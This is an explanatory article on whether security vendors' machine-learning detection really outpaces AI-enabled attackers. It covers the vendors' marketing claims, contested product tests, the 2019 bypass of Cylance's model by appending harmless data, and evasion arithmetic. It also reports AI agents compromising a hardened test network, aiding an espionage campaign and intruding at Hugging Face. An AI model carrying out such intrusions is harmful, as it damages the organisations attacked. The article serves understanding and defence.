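# Security vendors' claims that machine-learning detection beats AI-enabled attackers

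## How machine-learning detection works and what vendors claim for it

Security software decides whether a file, a program or a user's activity is malicious. Antivirus companies long relied on analysts who studied each attack and wrote a pattern for recognising it. Machine-learning detection uses a model trained on past examples of harmful and harmless files and activity. Several companies have built their sales pitch on it since about 2016. Cylance, which Stuart McClure and Ryan Permeh founded in 2012, sold it as a replacement for antivirus. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne sell it as part of endpoint protection, the software on individual computers and servers that blocks or reports attacks. The British firm Darktrace applies it to activity on a company's network, and Palo Alto Networks, a large maker of firewalls, has added it across its products.

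Security vendors have claimed, in various wordings, that machine-learning detection keeps defenders ahead of attackers. In recent years they have usually meant AI-enabled attackers, who use AI to write malware or deceptive messages, find software flaws, or run intrusions.

### Signatures and the gap they leave

A signature is a stored pattern that identifies a known piece or family of malware. In CXOTalk's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning with Stuart McClure, Cylance*, an early 2019 interview, McClure said that an analyst used to take a successful attack apart, write a signature for it and send the signature to everyone the attack had not yet reached. That worked when a new virus appeared every couple of months, but by 2019 McClure put the number of new attacks at almost half a million a day.

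Few new malware files are original work. SentinelOne explains in a buyer's guide that an attacker can add a few bytes to an existing file to make a new one that no stored pattern matches. Attackers also use packers, tools that compress or scramble a program's code so that the same malware looks different each time. CrowdStrike's *Defending Against Malware with Machine Learning* notes that attackers are free to work until somebody discovers the variant, writes a signature and delivers it. Harkins (2017) made the same point to a US Senate committee on Cylance's behalf in *Written Statement for the Record of Malcolm Harkins*, arguing that signature products need a "sacrificial lamb", a first victim whose infection supplies the pattern that protects everyone else.

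The account is accurate but incomplete, and it comes from companies selling the alternative. Cylance itself says elsewhere in its marketing that older products used heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb) and behavioural methods as well as pattern-matching.

### A static classifier, step by step

A static classifier is a model that classifies a file as malicious or benign from its contents, before the file runs. The clearest public account of how to build one is SentinelOne's *Detecting Malware Pre-execution with Static Analysis and Machine Learning*, an undated engineering post written as the company was introducing its own classifier.

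Engineers first collect many files, label each as malicious or benign, and measure its features. The operating system must be able to read a Windows program's structure, so an attacker cannot encrypt all of it. That structure shows when the program was compiled, with which compiler, and which system functions it might call. Other features include the file's size, the names of its internal sections and its entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Machine Learning*, the company's WildFire service also counts how often each byte value occurs and compares the counts with those of known malware families.

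Most learning algorithms accept only numbers, so engineers turn text into columns of ones and zeros. A file whose first section is named ".text" gets a 1 in the column for that name and a 0 in the columns for other names. SentinelOne began with about 60,000 raw features, which became more than a million columns. It dropped the columns that never varied or did little to separate malicious from benign files, and kept about 31,000.

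The next step is to train a model. SentinelOne settled on a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of if-else tests to a file's features and produces a probability that the file is malicious. The average across the trees is the file's score. Cylance used neural networks as its main method, and McClure spoke of more than two million features, but the sequence is the same. The company then ships the trained model to customers' machines, where it scores each new file. The software blocks files that score above a threshold and allows the rest.

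A model can flag a file that no analyst has examined because a new variant usually shares much of its structure with its relatives, and the score depends on the overall resemblance. This dependence on structure is also a weakness. SentinelOne's engineer listed among the method's disadvantages that it is "less likely to detect novel threats" and that counter-measures are easier to develop, because changing a file's structure is much easier than changing what the program does. Someone who adds ransomware to a legitimate application leaves most of the legitimate code in place, so the file may look harmless.

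The post is also unusually frank about how well SentinelOne's models work on new files. In cross-validation, where engineers train on most of a collection and test on the part they held back, the models scored about as well as published academic ones, some above 99.9% accuracy. On several thousand newly downloaded files, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 5%. If the starting point is one error in a thousand files and the drop is in percentage points, the models made roughly six to fifty times as many errors on the new files. SentinelOne's remedy was a larger and more varied training set.

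### Behavioural detection

Behavioural detection judges programs and users by what they do. On an endpoint, the software hooks into the operating system to monitor programs as they run. SentinelOne again uses ransomware as its example: a program that opens many files, calls encryption functions, writes new files and soon deletes the old ones looks highly suspicious, regardless of how its own file looked before it ran.

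Darktrace's version starts from normal activity instead of known attacks. In *Darktrace CEO*, written for *Fortune*, Hackett (2019) described software that learns the internal state of a customer's network and then watches for deviations. A laptop in the accounts department that begins copying files from an engineering server at three in the morning would stand out even if it used only legitimate tools. Darktrace says in *Preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks* that its self-learning methods are meant to decide whether something never seen before "looks suspicious". However, harmless changes such as a new employee or different software also depart from the baseline, while an intruder who works slowly with a stolen password may not.

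Vendors disagree about which approach handles new threats. In an undated explainer, Palo Alto Networks describes dynamic analysis, in which a service runs a suspect file in a virtual machine and records the result, as the only tool that can effectively detect unknown threats. It concedes that this can take several minutes and fails if the malware is inactive during the test. McClure objected that watching live behaviour detects an attack only after it has begun, by which time a banking trojan may already have stolen passwords. Most endpoint products now combine the methods, which is sensible, but it means that a result attributed to "the AI" may come from any of several components.

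### Two error rates and one threshold

The detection rate is the share of malicious items that a product flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend on where the vendor sets the threshold for flagging an item. Neither rate means much alone, because a product that flagged every item would have a detection rate of 100%.

An invented example shows the trade. Suppose a company's computers meet a million files in a month, of which 100 are malicious.

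| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Malware caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 |
| 0.80 | 97% | 0.1% | 97 | about 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 1% | 99 | about 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 catches nine more pieces of malware and adds about 9,900 false alarms. At the lowest setting, only about one alert in a hundred is real. Because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones, a false positive rate that looks negligible in a brochure can overwhelm the security operations centre (SOC), the staff who monitor and respond to alerts. If the product blocks files automatically, each false alarm also stops an employee from running a program.

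### Four claims

Marketing for these products tends to run together four separate claims:

1. The model recognises malware it has never seen.
2. It goes on doing so for years without updates.
3. The defender stays ahead of attackers who use AI.
4. AI agents can respond as fast as AI attackers act.

None of these claims implies the next. A classifier that catches new malware this month can still miss malware written next year. It can work for years against criminals who ignore it, then fail within a week once someone studies it. An agent can respond within seconds to a wrong verdict.

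### "Future-proof": 2016 to 2019

Cylance made the boldest claims of the period. In the Senate testimony of 22 March 2017, Harkins said that its main product, CylancePROTECT, offered "future-proof prediction and prevention" and could stop previously unseen attacks before they ran. By calling it "future-proof", he also claimed that the protection would last.

Competitors made similar promises about unseen malware. On 7 February 2017 SentinelOne (2017) announced a static engine that "predicts threats before they execute" without signatures. Its chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, called older antivirus "simply no match" for current malware and spoke of "leapfrogging" both the old products and newer rivals that offered only prevention. SentinelOne's own engineer has described this type of engine's weakness against novel threats. A week later CrowdStrike (2017) announced machine learning on the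 endpoint that would keep working without a cloud connection.

Harkins cited Cylance's work at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, where it found more than 2,000 pieces of previously undetected malware across more than 10,000 machines in under ten days. He also quoted a House committee's report on the agency's data breach, which concluded that faster deployment of the product would have prevented or reduced the damage. This is decent evidence that the model found things other tools had missed, but weaker evidence of prevention, since the malware was already on the machines. Harkins also gave no count of false alarms.

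The best-known figures appeared in BlackBerry Cylance's 2019 white paper *Not All Artificial Intelligence Is Created Equal*, which advertised a detection rate of at least 99.1%, against 50–60% for "legacy AV". A footnote attributes the 99.1% to an April 2018 test by NSS Labs, but the paper gives no source for the 50–60%. It gives no false positive rate alongside either figure. CrowdStrike's post advertises 99.5% detection, also without a false positive rate, though it advises buyers to ask about false positives and run their own tests.

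The white paper also makes the most striking version of the claim that detection works without updates, saying Cylance could stop threats "an average of 25 months before they are even created". This must mean that a finished model still flagged malware that first appeared about two years later. The text credits the finding to NSS Labs, but the footnote leads to a March 2018 test by a different laboratory, SE Labs. CrowdStrike said its engine blocked WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive outbreaks of 2017, "out of the box, without any updates", but it is hard to judge how much this shows without knowing the model's age.

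McClure said, however, that when Cylance missed a file or was unsure of one, it adjusted the weight of the relevant features and retrained, "24/7, all day, all week". The two statements can both be true, since an old model may remain useful while a new one is better, but Cylance evidently expected its models to need continuous retraining.

In CXOTalk's *Adversarial AI and Cybersecurity* (4 February 2019), McClure said that Cylance was "at least three years ahead" of attackers who use AI. He said this was because Cylance had not yet seen a sophisticated attacker use AI to defeat AI, and because an internal team spent its days trying to break the company's own models, using thousands of rented cloud computers, and fed whatever worked back into training. Neither reason gives a way to measure a lead in years, and Cylance would also have seen no such attacks if they were succeeding unnoticed.

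McClure qualified his claim as he made it, saying he expected AI-driven evasion to succeed against security products within three to five years: "I'm hoping not ours, but possibly ours." Later that year, researchers published a way to bypass Cylance's model.

McClure supported the estimate by arguing that defeating a detector with AI takes data, algorithms and security expertise. He held that a hostile state could readily supply the first two but would struggle to find the expertise, because perhaps 0.1% of hackers could find and exploit an unknown flaw and "humans are not easily scalable". By this reasoning, the lead would last as long as skilled attackers stayed scarce.

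Nicole Eagan, then Darktrace's chief executive, made a weaker claim. Eagan told Hackett in March 2019 that attackers would soon use AI too and that the result would be "a full-on war of algorithms", but did not predict who would win.

### "Machine speed": 2023 on

Vendors still make the older claims. BlackBerry's *Stay Ahead with Cylance AI*, an undated page that cites a 2024 award, promised to keep customers "one step ahead" of adversaries using AI and said that the company's model anticipates major attacks by an average of 18 months. The page cited no test for the figure and did not explain why it was seven months shorter than the 2019 figure. When Darktrace (2026) announced in March 2026 that Ed Jennings would become chief executive, he said that its platform detects attacks "even if they've never been seen before".

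Palo Alto Networks has made the most direct claims to a lead over attackers. In a release on 7 May 2024, its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said the company's Precision AI would put defenders ahead of attackers, possibly for the first time ever (Palo Alto Networks, 2024). If this would be the first time, the claim that Cylance was three years ahead in 2019 must be wrong. On 18 November 2025, the company forecast that 2026 would be the "Year of the Defender", with AI-driven defences giving defenders the advantage (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

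The claim about speed is new since 2023. It rests on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. SentinelOne said in March 2026 that "human supervised agentic investigations" would bring customers' security operations to machine speed. Darktrace went further in a 2026 release, promising autonomous response "at machine speed, without waiting on a human". CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 2 September that its agents could investigate a customer's computers, user accounts and cloud services at the same time. Customers choose how much autonomy each workflow has, from requiring human approval to fully autonomous execution. Human approval limits how fast the system can respond, but without it a false positive can cause an outage before anyone reviews the alert.

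CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first move to another machine. George Kurtz, its chief executive, told the company's conference on 1 September 2026 that the figure had fallen from 62 to 48 to 29 minutes, according to *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026). Alspach's transcript gives the fastest case of 2025 as 27 minutes, with the unit added in brackets. CrowdStrike's AI chief, Bartley Richardson, gave it as 27 seconds in *CoreWeave and CrowdStrike rethink AI-native cybersecurity* (Gayton, 2026), which fits far better with an overall figure of 29 minutes. The September release promises to cut investigations from hours to minutes, a large improvement but still slower than the 27-second breakout.

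Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' technology chief, said in an interview at the RSAC 2026 conference (CRN, *Palo Alto Networks CTO Lee Klarich*) that repair times for users of the company's XSIAM product were starting to fall from days to "single-digit minutes". On 7 May 2026, Rubin (2026) wrote in the company's *A New Era of Security* that AI-assisted attackers could get from first access to stolen data in as little as 25 minutes, and named single-digit minutes as the new standard for response. Six days later, the company's *Beyond the Frontier* put the attackers' time at 39 seconds. A response in single-digit minutes would be fast enough to stop a 25-minute attack but too slow to stop a 39-second one.

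CrowdStrike's SafeMind, launched on 1 September 2026, is the fullest product built on these ideas. It pairs an offensive model, Red Tempest, with a defensive one, Blue Solano. Software that CrowdStrike calls harnesses runs the two against each other in a loop, inside a digital replica of the customer's environment, so that each improves. The company built both on Nvidia's open Nemotron models and trained them on data from its own sensors, its analysts' notes on confirmed detections and fifteen years of incident response work. The loop automates roughly what McClure's team was doing in 2019.

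CrowdStrike (2026) advertised that SafeMind had a 29% higher detection rate than "leading frontier models and open-source baselines", with sixfold faster remediation and cost savings of 99%. Riley (2026), in *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab*, pointed out that the company neither named the comparison models nor described its method. The size of the gain is also unclear. If the baseline detection rate were 60%, 29% higher could mean about 77% as a relative increase or 89% as an increase in percentage points. The comparison is with other AI models doing defensive work, so a better score is a reason to prefer SafeMind to a general-purpose model, but it doesn't measure whether SafeMind keeps up with an attacker.

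### Whether the pitch has changed

The claim has changed considerably since 2019, when McClure described a lead that Cylance already had. Kurtz launched SafeMind with an account of the intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and concluded that "the attackers had frontier AI, and the defenders didn't". Kurtz then told defenders, "Adversaries have frontier capabilities. Now you do too," which is a promise that they can catch up.

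McClure's confidence rested on the scarcity of skilled attackers, but Kurtz told the conference that "the scarcity is over" and that every attacker now operates with the capabilities of a nation-state. Rubin reported that three weeks of AI-assisted analysis had matched a full year of manual penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses. Kurtz and Rubin both had products to sell on the strength of these claims, but if they are even roughly right, the argument Cylance gave in 2019 for a durable lead no longer holds.

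Arora's advice also moved away from the prevention pitch. "Don't spend all your money in protection," Arora said in December 2025, recommending detection and remediation (Axios, *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus*, 2025). In 2026 Arora told CNBC that nothing deployed "seven or 10 years ago" was ready for AI at machine speed, as reported in OODA Loop's *Palo Alto CEO says $1 trillion of cybersecurity infrastructure isn't ready*. Cylance was selling "future-proof" protection during that period, so a customer who believed Harkins in 2017 would now be hearing from a different vendor that the purchase was out of date.

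The tone at Palo Alto Networks changed quickly. About four months after the "Year of the Defender" forecast, Klarich was still optimistic that AI would help defenders more than attackers, but told CRN that this was "still uncertain" and that the first wave was "not feeling great". By May, Rubin was writing that AI could find and combine software flaws "at a scale that most defenders aren't prepared for". The company's 13 May post, *Beyond the Frontier* (2026), gave customers a "three-to-five-month window" to gain an advantage. Counted from the post, that window closed by mid-October 2026. The company did not say how to tell whether defenders had used it.

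The change is uneven. In March 2026 SentinelOne still described itself as keeping customers "one step ahead", a month after Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) described defenders as scrambling to stay ahead. Some of this difference is due to genre, since the standard company description at the end of a press release changes more slowly than a keynote. The commercial argument has also stayed much the same, with customers on old antivirus said to be losing to new malware in 2017 and customers without frontier AI said to be losing to agents in 2026. CrowdStrike's older post cautioned that "no one should rely on ML alone to protect endpoints", which applies to both versions of the argument.

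## Product tests and sales demonstrations

Product tests are mostly relevant to the first two of the vendors' four claims, that a model recognises malware it has never seen and that it continues to do so for years without updates. The strongest result in the vendors' favour comes from a test of Cylance's main product in early 2018.

### A 2015 model against later malware

SE Labs, a testing company in London, took a CylancePROTECT model from May 2015, put it on machines with no internet connection, and exposed it to malware that appeared later. SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) covers nine well-known families, including WannaCry, NotPetya and the ransomware Cerber and Locky, with five variants of each. The old model stopped 43 of the 45. SE Labs measured the model's lead over each variant as the time from the model's creation to the variant's first sighting. The lead ranged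 from 11 to 33 months and averaged 25, which is the source of the 25-month figure in Cylance's white paper.

This is a good result, because a product that relied on stored patterns and stopped updating in May 2015 would have had no patterns for these malware families. Cylance paid for the test and chose the model, so it could have picked one that happened to do well, but SE Labs dealt with this reasonably well. It collected the malware itself, showed it to Cylance only afterwards, and repeated the attacks on three later models with similar results.

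The advertised maximum lead of two years and nine months is correct for the Cerber variant, whose samples run to February 2018, 33 months after May 2015. The report's introduction and SE Labs' web page for the test both give this maximum, but they date the threats from February 2016 to November 2017, which would allow a lead of at most 30 months. Those dates are incomplete because they leave out the later Cerber samples.

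Cylance's infographic *Predictive Advantage* exaggerates the model's lead further. It dates Cerber's appearance to February 2018 and claims that customers had already been protected for 33 months. But SE Labs' Cerber samples start in December 2016, so the model's lead over the family was at most 19 months. Cylance (2018) also told customers that they could skip updates for over two years and remain protected from every family in the test, without mentioning the two threats that got through. SE Labs did not identify those two, and its tables list a lead for all 45.

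The sample was small, at 45 files, and the files were not independent because they were variants of nine families. Even if they had been independent, a score of 43 would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 85% to 99%. SE Labs tested no rival products, so it is unclear how much better Cylance's model was than a competitor's heuristics from the same month.

The origin of the variants is uncertain. SE Labs' *Predictive malware response testing methodology* (2018) sets out a plan to take one real file per family and make four altered versions in the laboratory, with changes meant to evade detection. The report, however, describes all five as found in the wild. If SE Labs did alter the files, the test was somewhat harder than it looks, but the method had no step in which the tester adjusted a file after seeing Cylance's verdict.

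The people behind WannaCry and Locky probably gave Cylance little thought. An attacker who wanted to evade it could obtain a copy, test a file against it, and change the file until the model let it through before releasing it. Leaving a model without updates for two years makes this easier, because its verdicts stay the same. The researchers who bypassed Cylance's model in 2019 studied the product first. The test is therefore decent evidence that an old model can recognise later malware, but it doesn't show that the model can resist an attacker who adapts to it.

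### The 48 samples

Cylance's sales demonstrations had drawn criticism well before the SE Labs test. Sean Gallagher investigated them in an April 2017 article for Ars Technica, which Low (2017) reposted in *Lawyers, Malware and Money*. In November 2016, Cylance supplied 48 malware samples to a systems engineer at a large company who was comparing security products. Cylance's product flagged all 48, while competing products flagged most of them. Curious, the engineer looked more closely at the files.

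Tests by the engineer, Ars Technica and outside researchers found malware in only two of the nine disputed files. Of the other seven, one appeared to contain a copy of the packing tool MPRESS, four were empty or corrupted, and two crashed when run.

SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* at one point wrongly calls all nine harmless. It also divides seven by 48 to get a "false positive rate" of just over 14.5%, but that is the share of Cylance's alarms that were false. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that were flagged, which was seven out of seven, though seven broken files are a poor guide to how Cylance handles ordinary software.

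The broken files made a large difference to the comparison. If the other 39 samples were genuine, and a rival flagged all 39 but none of the nine, it would score 81% with the broken files counted as malware and 95% without them.

Cylance blamed an engineer's mistake. "We don't give empty files on purpose," Chad Skipper, its vice president for product testing, told Gallagher. He said the company repacked known malware because attackers do the same to avoid signature-based detection. Cylance acknowledged that packing sometimes breaks a file, but its explanation did not convince the customer.

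Repacking imitates what criminals do, but it favours a product that has simply learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. Carl Gottlieb, a Cylance reseller who also ran a site for testing antivirus software, agreed that Cylance's product was very good at detecting packers. Zoltan Balazs of the testing firm MRG Effitas reported finding the names of two packers in the product's code. Cylance replied that Balazs's screenshot showed a malware sample, and Balazs posted a video to support his finding. Bryan Gale, Cylance's head of product marketing, said that the product would not typically block a file just because MPRESS had packed it.

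A tester could settle this by packing harmless programs with the same tools and checking whether the product blocked them. The product flagged all seven broken files, which were an accidental and rather poor version of that test.

Luis Corrons of Panda Security, a Cylance competitor, asked why anyone would manufacture samples when about 300,000 new ones appeared every day. The question was awkward for Cylance, whose sales pitch relied on the volume of new malware. But Vikram Phatak, the head of the testing company NSS Labs, told SecurityWeek that Cylance's approach was sound and only its execution was "problematic".

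### Settings, licences and missing updates

Sophos, a British competitor, had already accused Cylance of rigging its roadshow, the "Unbelievable Tour". According to Sophos, a customer at a 2016 event in Las Vegas asked to see how Cylance had configured the Sophos product and found default protections switched off. Sophos says it won the rerun after Cylance restored them. Gale denied the charge, saying Cylance enabled every feature of every product and let doubters in the audience inspect the settings.

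Sophos filmed a comparison of its own, then withdrew the video. It says it did so because Cylance had threatened the reseller that supplied the software. Gale complained that, in the video, Sophos had left Cylance's script controls off and set its memory defence to raise alerts without blocking. Each company accused the other of much the same thing, and neither demonstration is worth much as evidence.

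Sophos also pointed to two outside tests. In December 2015, the German laboratory AV-TEST gave Cylance 5.5 out of 6 for protection but counted 26 false alarms, against a group average of 3. In June 2016, at Sophos's request, MRG Effitas tested both companies' products on malware that was minutes old. Cylance blocked 91% of it and Sophos blocked 97%. Sophos, a competitor, selected these results, but they suggest that Cylance caught most new malware and raised too many false alarms.

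Cylance also moved to revoke the licences of two testers, the Austrian organisation AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas, while they were running joint comparisons. Peter Stelzhammer, a co-founder of AV-Comparatives, told Gallagher that Cylance trusted only sponsored tests "where they can dictate the methodology". Cylance responded that an AV-Comparatives employee had bought the software through an unrelated email account, and that the testers had used a version three months out of date to skew the results. The testers said their copy was current.

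Cylance paid AV-TEST to run a comparison to Cylance's specifications. In what Skipper called "the holiday test", AV-TEST kept Cylance's product and five unnamed rivals offline for five days, then introduced new malware. In another part, it switched off the products' filtering of malicious web addresses. These conditions weakened only the competitors' products, because Cylance's relied on neither live updates nor web filtering.

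Skipper argued in defence that real organisations fall behind on updates and turn filters off. Some do, but a comparison needs to reflect how often this happens. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, condemned both methods as biased, and AV-TEST's technology chief said the laboratory would not use them again. SE Labs also withheld updates, but it did not compare Cylance with products designed to need them.

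Cylance had a fair point about testing in general. Nearly everyone Gallagher interviewed, including testers, agreed that many antivirus tests were flawed. Most laboratories depended on vendors for their income. Corrons and a colleague at ESET, another competitor, had described products that detected a piece of malware only when its filename was its hash (a code computed from the file's contents), which is how some testers name their samples. Skipper complained that testers drew on shared lists of malware that other vendors had already seen. Independent researcher David Harley replied in SecurityWeek that laboratories use such lists mainly to certify products, since a test on malware that everyone knows would hardly show differences between them.

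### CrowdStrike v. NSS Labs

CrowdStrike took its objections to court. It had hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, but ended the arrangement because it was dissatisfied with the quality of the work. It complained that the tests treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS then obtained Falcon through a reseller and tested it for a public report.

In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs and asked the court to block publication of a test report that covered its Falcon product. The court refused, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017), and NSS published the report, which SearchSecurity says gave Falcon a "caution" rating.

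The two companies reached a confidential settlement in May 2019. In a statement reported in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS retracted the results and apologised. It admitted that its testing was incomplete and that it had not enabled Falcon's prevention features. CrowdStrike's lawyers write in *Injunction & Public Apology* that they later won an injunction and legal fees in an action to enforce the settlement.

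NSS retracted its 2017 rating of CrowdStrike's Falcon to end a lawsuit, so the retraction is not a neutral finding. But NSS admitted that it had tested Falcon's prevention with prevention switched off, and such a test is close to worthless. The rating therefore shouldn't count against CrowdStrike, though its withdrawal is no evidence that Falcon worked well.

NSS had filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO in September 2018. SearchSecurity reported that NSS objected in part to a draft AMTSO standard that required laboratories to tell vendors in advance how they would test their products. NSS compared this to giving out the answers before an exam. It dropped the case in December 2019 (NSS Labs, 2019).

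### False alarms in a laboratory and in an office

In the earlier example, a company's computers handle 1,000,000 files, 100 of them malicious. With a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, its product raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are correct. If a laboratory tests the same product on 100 malicious files and 100 harmless ones, the product raises 99 true alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms are correct. The only difference is the mix of files, and SE Labs' method for the Cylance test called for equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

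In the company's case, the product would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one harmless file in 10,000, for even half of its alarms to be real. A tester would have to run about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. In the Cylance test, SE Labs downloaded 50 popular programs and visited 50 popular websites. Cylance quarantined one program, a spreadsheet viewer, but SE Labs did not count this as an error because it came with potentially unwanted code. SE Labs also watched for mistakes on files already on the machine. For newly downloaded programs, finding no errors in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%.

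### The testing record to 2026

MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, runs a test that covers more of an intrusion than scanning a set of files does. Its staff imitate the techniques of known hacking groups and publish what each product detected, without ranking the vendors. In 2024 they also began recording how many alerts each product raised. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said that some vendors had "higher false-positive rates than detection rates", according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*.

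Participation has since fallen from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks took part in 2024 but withdrew in 2025, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives several other possible reasons. Charles Clancy, MITRE's technology chief, conceded that the test may have become too hard and that a forum for consulting vendors had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor cited the alert counts and the addition of cloud systems. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, thought the evaluations had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily for publicity.

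The evidence that the three companies feared a bad score is thin. Palo Alto Networks said on leaving that its product had detected 100% of the techniques in the previous two rounds. But SecurityWeek reported a warning from Allie Mellen of the analyst firm Forrester that vendors claiming 100% were probably showing selected results or using settings too aggressive for a real workplace. CrowdStrike, which missed the 2024 round but took part in 2025, now advertises "100% detection. 100% protection" from a MITRE evaluation.

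Most products that enter the conventional tests do well. AV-Comparatives approved 15 of the 16 business products it tested between March and June 2026, including CrowdStrike's. To be approved, a product had to block at least 90% of malware in each of two tests, raise no false alarms on business software, and raise fewer than fifty on other clean software or websites (J-Stories, 2026). A product could therefore miss one malicious file in ten and still pass.

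Vendors also choose which tests to enter. AV-Comparatives (2025) noted that the vendors in a 2025 test of targeted attacks "were confident of their ability to protect against these threats". Vendors that expected to do badly could stay out, so the published scores probably flatter the industry. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) does not list CrowdStrike, SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks among the vendors. CrowdStrike does not avoid SE Labs altogether, however, since it has publicised an SE Labs ransomware test in which Falcon stopped every direct attack with no false positives.

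None of this involves much AI on the attacking side. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026), which covers April to June, describes targeted attacks using "well-established techniques" along with threats then circulating on the internet.

AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), a September press release, opens by describing how a state-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate much of an espionage campaign. It reports that 11 of the 14 products tested passed. According to an automatically generated summary in DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), the test had 50 multi-stage scenarios, some of them built with AI's help, and the 11 products scored at least 92%. Bitdefender (2026) used the test to advertise "100% Prevention".

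These scores against realistic intrusions are encouraging. But if AI only helped write the scenarios beforehand, the tests did not include an attacker that tries something else when a first attempt fails.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 2 December that two OpenAI models, working autonomously, had compromised a simulated company network built by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a route through it. It was evaluating the models rather than any vendor's product, so the result doesn't show which products would have detected them. A laboratory could use such models as the attackers in a product test.

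SE Labs' newest programme, PIVOT, is more ambitious than its older tests but still relies on human attackers. Poireault reported that in July 2026 ethical hackers began testing products from vendors including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom by imitating state-backed and criminal groups. Simon Edwards, SE Labs' chief executive, cited attacks by autonomous AI agents as one reason for the programme. Testers follow each attack to its end, so they can tell whether a product stopped an intruder or raised an alert while the intruder moved on to other machines. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester are to check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027.

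## Experiments in which attackers try to defeat the detectors

Laboratories measure detection rates on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker whose file is blocked can change it and try again, and needs only one version to get through. A product with an excellent detection rate can therefore still fail to stop a persistent attacker.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a product has a 99% chance of catching each new variant of a piece of malware, independent of the results for other variants. Its chance of catching all of 100 variants is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

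| Detection rate per variant | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten misses, but an attacker who generates variants automatically can still get the same number past the detector by making ten times as many.

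Real tries are rarely independent, though, so the table can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. If all the variants share the feature the model reacts to, a model that catches one will catch the rest, and 100 tries are little better than one. Failed tries may also alert the defender. But an attacker who learns from each verdict will do better than the table suggests. A variant that works against a private copy of the product will probably work against every customer with the same model, at least until the next update.

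### The 2019 Cylance bypass

On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber published a bypass of Cylance's model. They found that adding harmless material to a malicious file could make the model classify it as benign, without any change to the malware. Skylight reported that the bypass worked on nearly 90% of 384 samples.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software flaws, gives two lower success rates for the bypass. One is a reported rate of about 85%, which suggests that the centre did not run its own test, and the other is 50%, from Cylance's internal testing. The advisory doesn't describe Cylance's sample, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The gap makes little practical difference, because even at 50%, an attacker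 who started with five unrelated pieces of malware would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one past the model. The centre concluded that on either figure, "attacker effort to find a successful bypass would be low".

Cylance sent out a patch on 21 July, three days after publication. The company said it had added controls to detect tampering with a file's features and keep it from affecting the score, strengthened the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

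Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated", but the CERT Coordination Center was less sure. It expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. However, it regarded the flaw as one of a broad class of machine-learning weaknesses, for which it did not expect "an easy solution". It thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the detector by tampering with the remaining features. It inferred this from researchers' repeated success in fooling image-recognition neural networks, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made them harder to manipulate than images.

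The bypass came about five and a half months after McClure said that Cylance was at least three years ahead of attackers who use AI. The advisory doesn't mention Ashkenazy and Zini using AI, so their work doesn't strictly contradict McClure. But it seriously weakens the argument, which relied on a shortage of people with the skill to defeat a detector. Two skilled people were enough to find a method that the CERT Coordination Center judged unsophisticated attackers could then apply to any program they had. A lead over attackers who use AI is worth little if others can get through without it. Cylance's own model-breaking team had either missed the weakness or not fixed it.

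### Random changes to files

A year before the bypass, machine learning had done well in an evasion experiment. For *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues randomly altered 1,000 malicious files, up to ten times each, in ways meant to leave the malware working. They scanned the results with four commercial antivirus products, which the licences barred them from naming, and with two research models trained on about two million files. One model looked for short sequences of bytes, and the other, MalConv, was a neural network that read a file's raw bytes.

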